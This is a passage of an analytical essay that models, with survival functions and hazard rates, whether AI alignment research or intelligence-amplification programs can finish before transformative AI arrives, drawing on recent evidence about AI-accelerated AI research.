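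Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used logarithmic returns to compare safety work for AI arriving within 20 years with safety work for AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. The value of a little extra work for either case is the probability of that case times the work's relevance to it, divided by the total work people will have done by the time AI arrives. In the median estimates he collected from colleagues, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and a problem due later would receive 10 times as much work in total. Since 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 is about 3.3, extra work for early arrival was roughly three times as valuable as extra work for late arrival.

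That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt's alternative model assumes instead that work grows in proportion to what people have already done. It ignores relevance and compares only the probabilities and the work done so far. Past work on the late case was three times as large as on the early case, so the ratio of early to late value is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. Work for late arrival is therefore about 1.5 times as valuable as work for early arrival. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither case beat the other by several orders of magnitude, and warned that using another person's estimates could reverse the result.

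The probabilities have changed a great deal since 2015. With the 8-year median of the illustrative example, arrival within 20 years is nearly five times as likely as arrival in the following 50. If his other estimates stayed the same, both models would now favour work for early arrival. This is an argument against slow programs, which help only if AI comes late, when many other people will have had time to contribute. The argument is weaker against a program with many serial stages, because logarithmic returns treat a person-year in 2040 as a substitute for one today, apart from its relevance, and researchers who start in 2040 cannot make up the lost years when the stages must be done in order.

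### Work remaining in a growing field

The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to reduce some of this uncertainty by estimating how much work has been done so far. Its author asked several versions of Claude and ChatGPT how many person-years people had spent on AI safety and alignment since 2001. The models gave different ranges, two of which did not overlap. Much of the difference came from how far they scaled up Stephen McAleese's count of full-time safety researchers. The author kept the lowest and highest figures, 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, whose geometric mean is about 10,000.

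The essay compares this total with those for older problems, again using Claude's estimates. Making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over about 200 years. The Apollo Moon landings and the rocketry behind them took 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years over 69 years, so a hundred times as much work took about a third of the time. After 10,000 person-years, steam engine safety was nearly finished, while rocket engineers around 1950 were still working with variants of the German V-2 missile. The author judges that alignment is less complete than steam engine safety was at that point but more complete than rocketry was, and guesses that it is about 10% done. The guess rises to 20% if detailed work that AI might do under supervision is excluded.

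These percentages are what the author calls a gut feeling, and the person-year estimates do little to support them. They also make the person-years unnecessary for predicting a date. If a fraction f of the work is done and the cumulative total grows at a continuous rate g, the remaining time is

X = ln(1/f) / g.

The essay uses growth of about 20% a year, from McAleese's analysis. It also quotes Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training program for safety researchers and who, citing the same analysis, gives 25%. With continuous growth of 25% a year, cumulative work grows fivefold in 6.4 years and tenfold in 9.2. At that growth, today's work rate is a quarter of the past total per year. The next table starts from this rate and varies what happens afterwards.

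| Share of the work already done | Work rate stays constant | Work rate grows 12.5% a year | Work rate grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 years | 8.8 years | 6.4 years |
| 10% | 36 years | 13.6 years | 9.2 years |
| 1% | 396 years | 31 years | 18 years |

The top left entry matches the illustrative program. If the work is 20% done, the remainder is four times the past total, and researchers who add a quarter of the past total each year need 16 research-years to finish. Growth in staff would shorten this to 6.4 calendar years, but only if new people are as productive as the present ones and no sequence of stages takes longer than that. If extra staff do not speed up the work, as assumed for the illustrative program, it still takes 16 calendar years.

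The essay's answer to whether the field will finish in time is "Very likely not". Its author hopes for at least five more years before AGI and wants alignment finished by then. If the field grows 20% a year, its cumulative work after five years would be about two and a half times today's total. That would take the field from 10% to 25% done, or from 20% to 50%. With 50% annual growth, the total would be about four times today's, and the field would be 40% or 80% done. The author therefore proposes more than doubling the growth rate, and argues that a lack of money for training limits growth more than a shortage of applicants does.

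The answer depends heavily on the five-year deadline. The author assumes that 5 to 20 years remain, and at 20% annual growth the same formula gives completion in about 9 to 13 years, well inside that range. But the author also expects a long final phase in which researchers already know what to do and painstakingly reduce the chance of failure, as engineers did with steam boilers. If the 10% and 20% figures leave out part of that phase, the formula gives a date that is too early.

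A final phase of this kind may not have a clear end. The working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that each year of safety work before launch cuts the probability of catastrophe by a fixed proportion, so it needs no completion date. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, it is about 22% after eight years. A planner who wants a completion date from this model must first choose an acceptable level of risk.

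### The chance of never finishing

All the distributions above eventually reach 100%, but some programs never succeed. The theory may rest on a mistake, the funding may end for good, or the problem may have no solution. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* discusses a scale of difficulty by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, that goes beyond Apollo to "P vs. NP" and then to "Impossible". P vs. NP is an open question about whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have worked on it for 55 years and have mainly ruled out possible approaches. The essay says alignment is probably not like this, but acknowledges that it may need an idea nobody has had yet.

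The remedy is to multiply. If p is the probability that the program can ever succeed, then

P(X < t) = p × P(X < t, given that it can succeed).

Suppose the program with four 4-year stages has a 60% chance of ever succeeding. Its chance of finishing by year 16 then falls from the 57% in the table to 34%, and its chance of finishing by any later year never rises above 60%.

Accounting for failure by assuming longer stages, instead of including a separate chance of failure, overestimates what extra time can achieve. Both methods give a 34% chance of finishing by year 16 if the longer stages raise the average total from 16 years to about 22. But if AI's arrival moved from year 16 to year 32, the program would have an 84% chance of being ready under the first method and 57% under the second. A planner who treats failure as lateness will therefore put too many resources into gaining time for programs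 that may not work at all.

Keeping p separate also makes it possible to update p when a program has produced no results. If the same program has not finished after 16 years, the chance that it can ever succeed falls from 60% to 39%, and after 24 years it falls to 18%. It falls because a program that can succeed might have finished by then. In the discussion of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt advised against modelling these later revisions when deciding what to do now. Today's best estimate of p is enough, and the value of the program is p times what it would be worth if it were certain that it could succeed.

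## Combining the two distributions when they are independent

When the completion date is uncertain, a planner can find the probability of finishing in time by looking up the survival function for every year in which the program might finish and averaging the results, weighting each year by the chance that the program finishes then.

### Adding up the completion dates

Suppose a program has a 25% chance of taking 8 years, a 50% chance of taking 16 and a 25% chance of taking 24. With the constant hazard of the illustrative example, the chances that AI has not arrived by those years are 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The in-time probability is

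(25% × 50%) + (50% × 25%) + (25% × 12.5%) = 28%.

With a smooth curve instead of three dates, the sum becomes an integral:

P(X < T) = ∫ f(t) × S(t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

Here f(t) is the density of the program's completion time X, and S(t) is the survival function of the AI arrival time T. Multiplying them is valid only if X and T are independent, which fails if, for example, a funding boom speeds up both alignment and AI capabilities research. The probability p that the program ever succeeds multiplies the integral, and an adoption lag of L years changes S(t) to S(t + L).

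The three-date program is slightly more likely to finish in time than one that takes exactly 16 years, which has a 25% chance. Both take 16 years on average, but finishing 8 years early raises the chance by 25 percentage points, while finishing 8 years late lowers it by only 12.5.

The integral has a simple solution when both dates have a constant hazard. The chance that one event comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates. *Unit Shiha Distribution and its Applications to Engineering and Medical Data* (2026) contains the same ratio. A program with a single stage averaging 16 years has a rate of 1/16, or 0.0625 a year, and a median AI arrival of 8 years corresponds to a rate of 0.0866, so the program has a 42% chance of finishing first. If the program instead has four stages averaging 4 years each, each stage has a 74% chance of finishing before AI arrives, given that AI had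 not arrived when the stage began. The chance that all four finish in time is 0.74⁴, or 30%. For 16 stages averaging one year each, the chance is 26%, close to the 25% for a fixed completion date.

Most other pairs of curves need a computer. A simulation is often easier to set up than the integral:

1. Draw a random completion time from the program's distribution. If the program might never succeed, first draw whether it can, and count a failure if it can't.
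2. Draw a random arrival time from the AI forecast.
3. Count a success if the completion time is the smaller of the two.
4. Repeat this many times and divide the number of successes by the number of repetitions.

With 10,000 repetitions and a true probability near 28%, the random error is typically about half a percentage point. That is far smaller than the uncertainty in the forecasts, so more repetitions add little.

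Reliability engineers have studied the same problem for 70 years under the name of the stress-strength model. According to *The Stress-Strength Model And Its Generalizations*, Birnbaum was perhaps the first to describe it, in 1956. He considered a mass-produced component whose strength varies slightly from copy to copy. The assembly around each copy exposes it to a maximum stress that also varies, and the component fails if the stress exceeds its strength. For a research program, T corresponds to strength and X to stress. James, Xavier and Sebastian point out in *Stress-strength reliability estimation for type-1 pathway generated exponential distribution* (2023) that the same probability can measure how well a medical treatment works, by comparing the responses of treated and untreated patients.

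Engineers and doctors can estimate the two distributions from samples, and James and colleagues derive confidence intervals for the result. A planner can use the same integral but has no sample of past arrivals of transformative AI from which to estimate a distribution. *Marshall-Olkin exponential shock model covering all range of dependence* (2020) treats the two quantities as competing risks, where the data show only which event came first and when. Likewise, if AI arrives first and ends the program, nobody will learn how much longer the research would have taken.

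### The 16-year program with uncertain dates

The illustrative example can instead use a log-normal arrival time with a median of 8 years and a log standard deviation of 1, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 3 and 22 years. If the program takes exactly 16 years, it finishes 0.69 standard deviations above the median arrival time on the log scale, because ln(16/8) = 0.69. The chance that AI arrives later than that is 0.24, nearly the same as with the constant hazard.

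Now let the completion time be log-normal too, with a median of 16 years and a log standard deviation of 0.6, so that about two thirds of its probability lies between 9 and 29 years. Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025), in *Analyzing lognormal data*, explain that such distributions arise when causes of variation multiply instead of adding, which is plausible for research if each difficulty lengthens the remaining work by some percentage. They also explain that the ratio of two log-normal quantities is itself log-normal. This gives an exact answer without a simulation, because the program is in time whenever the ratio T/X is greater than 1:

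P(X < T) = Φ( ln(median of T / median of X) / √(σ_T² + σ_X²) ).

Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, and the two σ's are the log standard deviations. The numerator is −0.69 and the denominator is the square root of 1 + 0.36, or 1.17. Their ratio is −0.59, so the probability of finishing in time is Φ(−0.59), or 0.28. The next table breaks this probability down by completion date.

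| Program finishes | Chance of finishing then | Average chance that AI has not arrived | Contribution to in-time probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 8 | 12.4% | 61% | 7.6% |
| Years 8 to 16 | 37.6% | 35% | 13.3% |
| Years 16 to 32 | 37.6% | 16% | 6.1% |
| After year 32 | 12.4% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 27.6% |

Three quarters of the probability of finishing in time comes from cases where the program takes less than its median of 16 years. A planner who wants a better estimate should therefore study how the program might finish early, since the estimate changes little if a slow program takes 50 years instead of 35.

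Uncertainty about the completion date moves the answer towards 50%, because it makes the denominator in the log-normal formula larger. It therefore helps only programs that would otherwise have less than a 50% chance of finishing in time. Under the same AI forecast, a program that takes exactly 4 years has a 76% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. If 4 years is instead its median, with a log standard deviation of 0.6, the chance falls to 72%.

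### Why comparing medians misleads

The medians alone, 16 years for the program and 8 for the arrival of transformative AI, don't establish that the program will be too late. For log-normal distributions, they show that the probability of finishing in time is below 50%, but not how far below, which a funder needs to know. With the same medians, a program that takes exactly 16 years would have a 1% chance of being in time if the log standard deviation of the arrival time were 0.3 instead of 1, and a 32% chance if it were 1.5.

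When the two distributions have different shapes, comparing their medians can give the wrong answer about which is likely to come first. Suppose a program has a 40% chance of taking 5 years and a 60% chance of taking 10, while AI has a 60% chance of arriving in year 9 and a 40% chance of arriving in year 20. The program's median is 10 years and AI's is 9. But the program finishes before AI arrives if it takes 5 years, or if it takes 10 and AI takes 20. The probability that it finishes in time is therefore 40% + (60% × 40%), or 64%.

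The same problem arises with the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which researchers often use to compare the medians of two groups. According to *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, it tests for equal medians only if the two distributions differ in location alone. Otherwise it tests whether a random member of one group has an even chance of scoring lower than a random member of the other.

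A comment on *New cause area*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about human intelligence amplification, shows how easily this mistake enters a funding discussion. The commenter raises the common objection that an enhanced child born today would need at least 20 to 25 years to become a researcher, while AGI may arrive within 15. That objection is decisive only for someone who is certain AGI will arrive within 15 years, and the post rejects even 80% confidence in that. If the chance were 80%, with a constant hazard, the child would still have a 7% to 12% chance of reaching age 20 to 25 before AGI arrives. The funder has to weigh that chance against the cost.

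### Benson-Tilsen's model

*The benefit of intervening sooner* applies the integral to intelligence amplification. Benson-Tilsen allows a 20-year wait once a working method exists. The amplified people then have to complete ten stages of research in sequence, each taking two years on average, independently of the others. Including the wait, this takes 40 years on average. He compares this with a 5% chance each year of "AGI ruin", his term for AGI destroying the world.

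He published Python code that evaluates the integral, but because the hazard is constant, it can also be calculated by hand. The chance of surviving the first 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or 35.8%. Each research stage then finishes at a rate of 0.5 a year, while ruin arrives at a rate of 0.0513 a year, the continuous equivalent of 5% a year. A stage finishes before ruin with probability 0.5/0.5513, or 90.7%, and all ten stages do so with probability 0.907¹⁰, or 37.7%. Multiplying 35.8% by 37.7% gives an in-time probability of about 0.135 for a method that exists today.

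No such method exists today, so under Benson-Tilsen's assumptions the true figure must be lower. Each year of delay multiplies the chance by 0.95. If the method arrives in 5 years, the chance is 10.4%, and if it arrives in 10 years, it is 8.1%. He reports the difference, 0.023, as the value of having the method in 5 years instead of 10.

### What an earlier start gains

The same reasoning gives the value of an earlier start under any forecast. If the plan takes t years and can begin in year s₁ or in the later year s₂, the gain is the chance that AGI arrives between t + s₁ and t + s₂, averaged over all the possible durations:

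gain = ∫ f(t) × [S(t + s₁) − S(t + s₂)] dt.

If the density of AGI's arrival changes little between the two completion dates, this reduces to Benson-Tilsen's rule, which multiplies the density by n, the number of years gained. In his simplest example, AGI ruin has a 1% chance of happening in each of the next 100 years, so the density is constant. Starting n years sooner then lowers the risk by about n percentage points, multiplied by the chance that the plan takes less than 100 years.

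The next table compares the rule with the full results of his main model. The rule uses the density of arrival at the midpoint between the two average completion dates, which is year 47.5 for the first row.

| Method exists in | Reduction in risk, full model | Density times n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years instead of 10 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| 5 years instead of 15 | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| 10 years instead of 15 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
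| 10 years instead of 20 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

The rule's estimate is slightly too low because it ignores the chance that the plan finishes early, when the density is higher. It is still accurate enough for most purposes, given how uncertain the 5% is.

Benson-Tilsen's even shorter version, that n years are worth about n/2 or n/3 percentage points, is less reliable because it depends on the forecast. Changing only the yearly chance of ruin in the same model shows this.

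| Yearly chance of AGI ruin | In-time probability if the method existed today | Gain from having it in 10 years instead of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 3.0 points |
| 2% | 45% | 3.5 points |
| 3% | 30% | 3.1 points |
| 5% | 13.5% | 1.8 points |
| 8.3% (median of 8 years) | 3.6% | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.3 points |

The gain is largest when the chance of AGI is about 2% a year. If AGI is less likely than that, disaster is unlikely to fall within the five years gained, and if it is much more likely, disaster has usually happened before the plan could finish. Benson-Tilsen is right that somewhat later forecasts raise the gain, but only until the chance falls to about 2% a year. At 10% a year, even n/3 is more than six times too high.

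Benson-Tilsen considers such an early forecast in the *FAQ*, where he compares saving the world in year 40 with saving it in year 50. The earlier date lowers existential risk by 5 percentage points at a 5% hazard and by about 1 point at 10%, and he argues that even one point is very valuable. LessWrong's curation notice for the essay accepted this argument, although its writer expects AGI sooner than Benson-Tilsen does. Slow plans do keep some value under an early forecast, but doubling the hazard removes four fifths of the gain, so a funder with a 10% hazard needs the plan to cost about a fifth as much, or be about five times as effective, as a funder with a 5% hazard does.

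Benson-Tilsen says that readers should reduce all these gains to account for the chance that AGI causes no ruin even without the plan and the chance that the amplified people never solve alignment. If AGI without the plan had a 50% chance of causing ruin, and the amplified people had a 60% chance of ever solving alignment, the gain of 0.023 would fall to about 0.007. He calls the model arguably optimistic about how quickly they would succeed, since it gives them a 93% chance of solving alignment within 50 years of the method's invention. He also says that speeding up such a plan by 5 or 10 years may not be plausible. The assumption of independence could understate the plan's chance of finishing before AGI. He argues in the *FAQ* that a credible route to greater human intelligence might weaken the motive to build AGI.

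## Constant, rising and falling chances of arrival per year

The illustrative example and Benson-Tilsen's model both assume that the chance of AI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't arrived already, is constant. This assumption strongly affects estimates for slow programs. Two forecasters who share a median of 8 years but disagree about how the yearly chance changes can give a 32-year program probabilities of finishing in time that differ by a factor of thousands.

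### A constant hazard works like an interest rate

An investor who can earn 9% a year should value £100 due in 16 years at about £25 today, because £25 invested now would grow to roughly £100 by then. A constant hazard reduces the value of future research in the same way. If h is the hazard in continuous time, a result that would be worth V if it were ready now, but will only be ready in year t, is worth

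V × S(t) = V × e^(−ht).

This is the formula for discounting V at an interest rate of h. With the 8-year median, h is ln(2)/8, or about 0.087. A funder who also discounts future benefits for other reasons can add the two rates. With an extra rate of 0.02, the 16-year program keeps 18% of its value instead of 25%.

The discount rate is the same however far ahead the funder looks. Each extra 8 years of work halves a program's value, so a 24-year program needs twice the payoff of a 16-year one to justify the same support. Postponing both by five years would reduce their values by the same proportion, so the better choice would stay the same.

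A constant hazard also has no memory, which means that a year without AI tells a forecaster nothing about the years that follow:

P(T > s + t, given that T > s) = S(s + t) / S(s) = S(t).

With a constant hazard h, the expected wait is 1/h, or 11.5 years. If a year passes without transformative AI, the expected wait is still 11.5 years and the median is still 8. The 5% hazard in *The benefit of intervening sooner* gives an average wait of just under 20 years, so someone who adopted it in 2022 and never revised it would still expect the same wait in 2026.

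The program's past progress does affect its chance of finishing in time. If its researchers complete one research-year of work and AI does not arrive during that year, 15 years of work remain and the probability of finishing in time rises from 25% to 27%. If they complete nothing that year, it stays at 25%.

### Three curves with the same median

A radioactive atom has a constant hazard because it doesn't age. The hazard for transformative AI could well change over time, because researchers learn and companies build on earlier work.

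The Weibull distribution can represent a rising hazard. With a median of 8 years, its survival function is 0.5^((t/8)^k), where k is the shape parameter. A shape of 1 gives the constant hazard, and a shape of 2 gives a hazard that grows in proportion to time. To represent a hazard that peaks early and then falls, the table uses a rate of 0.12 a year for five years and 0.03 a year after that, which puts the median at 8.1 years.

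| Hazard | Chance of arrival in year 1 | Chance in year 16, if not before | S(4) | S(8) | S(16) | S(32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1.1% | 28.5% | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00002 |
| Constant | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Falling | 11.3% | 3.0% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

A program that takes 32 years has about a one in four chance of finishing in time if the hazard falls, and about one in 65,000 if it rises. A 4-year program has a better chance if the hazard rises, because a rising hazard is relatively low in the first few years.

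The effect of a delay also depends heavily on the hazard. If developers need two years to adopt the result of the 16-year program, the program loses 52% of its in-time probability under the rising hazard, 16% under the constant one and 6% under the falling one. The possibility of an early finish matters most when the hazard rises. The three-date program described earlier, which takes 8, 16 or 24 years, has an in-time probability of 16% under the rising hazard, and four fifths of that comes from the 8-year case. Under the falling hazard, its in-time probability is 40%, and the 24-year case contributes a fifth of that.

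Under a falling hazard, a slow program's prospects also improve quickly if the dangerous early years pass without AI. If five years pass without AI and the 16-year program is on schedule, its chance of finishing in time is 72% under the falling hazard, 39% under the constant one and 8% under the rising one. A falling hazard therefore favours starting the serial stages now and postponing expensive parallel work until the early danger has passed.

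Published forecasts suggest that the yearly chance of AGI arriving, if it has not arrived already, rises and then falls. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are about 3, 12 and 100 years away. Between years 3 and 12, his probability that AGI has not yet arrived drops from 90% to 50%, which is an average chance of arrival of 6.3% a year. The average is 3.5% a year before that and 1.8% a year afterwards. Kokotajlo's percentiles, in Ord's round figures of 1, 4 and 25 years, give 10% in the first year, 18% a year for the next three and 7% a year after that. Part of the later fall may reflect the forecasters' uncertainty about how high the yearly chance is, rather than a belief that progress will slow.

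### Investment, automation and a rising hazard

The chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, rises over time if it still requires several discoveries in sequence. If four are missing, the first alone isn't enough, so the chance starts close to zero and grows as researchers make the discoveries.

If nobody knows even roughly how much work remains, growing investment may not raise the chance per year that transformative AI arrives. In Cotton-Barratt's Pareto model, the chance of success per year is a constant multiplied by the growth rate of total effort, so it rises only if that growth rate increases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power used to train AI models has grown four to five times a year since 2010, and that the number of staff at leading companies grew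 two to three times a year from 2023 to 2025. Such growth could justify estimating a high chance of arrival per year, but estimating a rising chance would require evidence that the growth rate is increasing.

The main possible cause of acceleration is AI's growing role in AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which rates its research and development work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led the task or did large parts of it under close human direction, but Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

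The median OpenAI researcher's use of AI also rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced.

These figures measure how much AI the companies use, but research might not speed up if the remaining problems became harder. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was also very uncertain about that share. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

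If benchmark progress is a fair measure of effective effort, doubling its speed would double the hazard in the Pareto model, raising the yearly chance in the illustrative example from 8.3% to about 16%. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a minor blog, says that METR's estimate of the speedup falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. With that speedup, the yearly chance would rise only to about 11%. METR also acknowledged that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

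The finding still surprised well-informed people. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. This is good evidence that the hazard has risen recently. Whether it will keep rising depends on whether AI's contribution to AI research can sustain itself.

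### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while human staff, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. If the loop is too weak for that, progress with fixed inputs gradually slows.

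They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Their rough calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so a given percentage gain in efficiency seems to need about the same percentage increase in effort.
2. Raising the index by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, and therefore about 15% more research effort.
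3. The loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, because the gain then supplies the effort that the next point needs.

Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated their gains, so the true average may be lower than 9%. They also think the gain per point has been increasing, so recent points may have added more than the average.

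More recent reports suggest a stronger loop, but they are weak evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the doubling were real, the loop would pass the 15% threshold unless the newer model scored more than about five points higher. METR gave these polls little weight because staff put little effort into answering them, and because making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

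Others judge the loop to be much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9% and 15% differ by less than a factor of two, but this smaller gap depends on a productivity figure that they consider too high. However, in a July 2026 note for METR, two of them wrote that none of the evidence for bottlenecks was overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

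A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress while companies keep adding staff and chips. When that growth slows, progress slows too, and the hazard probably falls. A loop above the threshold could keep the hazard rising after investment levels off.

### Why the hazard might later fall

Ord points out that companies can't go on redirecting existing chip production to AI. That production was a very large reserve. Before ChatGPT appeared, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mainly for video games, as Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* explains, and large quantities of digital text were ready for training. Further growth requires building new factories, power supplies and data centres, which takes longer than redirecting existing production.

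Money is another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by 81, and investment can't outgrow the whole economy indefinitely. Local opposition is a further obstacle and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

In the Pareto model, the falling curve's drop from 0.12 to 0.03 a year means that total effort grows a quarter as fast as before. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power doubles about every seven months. If computing power is a fair proxy for effort, the hazard would fall by this much when the doubling time lengthened to 28 months.

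Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum about his work on AI and compute. In the interview he adds that the supply of human writing is limited, since each year's new books and scientific papers add little to what companies have already collected. He also thinks that AI may need new concepts, which current systems haven't shown they can invent. If scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, he would see that as a sign that improving existing algorithms may not be enough.

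Automated research could run into its own limits. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to an apple-picking robot that gathers the low-hanging fruit and leaves the rest. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which a burst of progress could end. AI may improve one part of the process until a part it can't improve limits progress. Or an algorithm may approach a natural ceiling. For example, a program that runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. They also think AI could become much better at narrow, easily checked tasks but not at work that is harder to check. The hazard would then rise less than benchmarks suggest, because AI would need broad abilities to take over.

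Some algorithmic improvements also work well only in very large training runs, so automated researchers might run out of useful improvements once computing power stopped growing. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but expects the effect to be small. He thinks companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, so growth in computing power would inflate their figures only slightly. His conclusion depends on a guess about how companies take these measurements, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check it.

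According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it has seen no sign of flattening, although human code review is already a bottleneck at the company. METR also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Neither view is much evidence about the 2030s. The evidence for a rising hazard comes mainly from the past year, while most of the limits on chips, power and money would take effect later. A hazard that rises for some years and then falls fits the recent evidence and the later limits better than one that rises forever.

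### Observations that would separate the curves

A few more years without transformative AI would be weak evidence about which curve is right. If a forecaster gives the rising, constant and falling curves equal probability today and five years pass without transformative AI, the rising curve becomes the most probable at 39%, against 33% for the constant curve and 28% for the falling one, because the chance of arrival in those years is lowest under the rising curve. The order reverses only after much longer. After 16 years without transformative AI, the falling curve has a probability of 56% and the rising curve 9%.

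Measurements of progress could distinguish the curves much sooner. They would be most informative if growth in computing power and research staff slowed. If capabilities still improved at an accelerating rate, the feedback loop would probably be sustaining itself, which would support a rising hazard. If progress in capabilities slowed too, that would support a falling hazard. A constant hazard would look more plausible if investment kept growing at today's rate and capabilities improved at a steady rate, even as AI took over more of the research. Ord expects this slowdown from 2027, so the next year or two will be a useful first test.

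Researchers could also track the gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch index. A sustained rise from 9% to more than 15% would be strong evidence for a rising hazard, particularly if it were measured in controlled experiments rather than staff surveys. The evidence would be stronger still if other developers showed the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, and if it extended to tasks without easily checked answers.

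The companies hold much of the necessary information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic plans to keep publishing its automation figures, according to Anjaly Raj's *AI is now building AI*, but it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that existing evidence is not enough to forecast automated AI research, and that extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

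## How the tail of the forecast changes the value of slow programs

In the comparison of rising, constant and falling hazards, the forecaster knew each curve. A forecaster may instead believe that the hazard is constant but not know its value. This uncertainty alone produces a heavy tail, with more probability on very late dates than under a known constant hazard.

Suppose the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives is constant and equally likely to be 20% or 2%. The average chance for the coming year is then 11%. The probability of ten years passing without transformative AI is 11% if the yearly chance is 20%, and 82% if it is 2%. After ten such years, the lower figure should therefore be given a probability of 88%, and the average chance for the following year falls to about 4%. This estimate falls even though the true yearly chance is constant, because each year without arrival is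 evidence for the lower figure.

### The simplest curve for an unknown hazard

The hazard could have any positive value, so a fuller calculation averages over all of them. The simplest version gives the unknown hazard, λ, an exponential distribution with an average of 1/b. If λ were known, the chance of no arrival by year t would be e^(−λt). Weighting this by the probability of each λ gives

S(t) = ∫ b e^(−bλ) × e^(−λt) dλ = b / (b + t), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

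With b = 8 the median is 8 years, as in the illustrative example. The unknown hazard is equally likely to be above or below the constant hazard used so far, so this forecaster is just less sure.

| Year | S(t), known constant hazard | S(t), unknown hazard, b = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 67% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 25% | 33% |
| 32 | 6% | 20% |
| 64 | 0.4% | 11% |

The 16-year program's probability of finishing in time rises by 8 percentage points, and a 32-year program's more than triples. A 4-year program's probability falls slightly, because some of the possible hazard rates are very high.

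If transformative AI has not arrived after s years, Bayes' rule gives the same kind of curve with b + s in place of b. The expected hazard is then 1/(b + s), which is 12.5% a year today, 6.3% after 8 years and 2.5% after 32. The median remaining wait grows from 8 years today to 16 after 8 years without arrival, whereas it would stay at 8 if the hazard were known and constant.

Replacing the unknown hazard with its average seriously understates the 16-year program's chance of finishing in time. A known hazard of 12.5% a year would give it a 14% chance instead of 33%. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a comparison of several hazard distributions that have the same average but different survival curves.

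Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give a more general formula, which lets a planner choose how uncertain the hazard is. If it has a gamma distribution,

S(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−a).

The standard deviation of the hazard is its average divided by √a. Setting a = 1 gives the simple curve above, and a very large a gives almost the same result as a known hazard. Someone who thinks the hazard is probably within 50% of its average could use a = 4.

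### Davidson's count of failures

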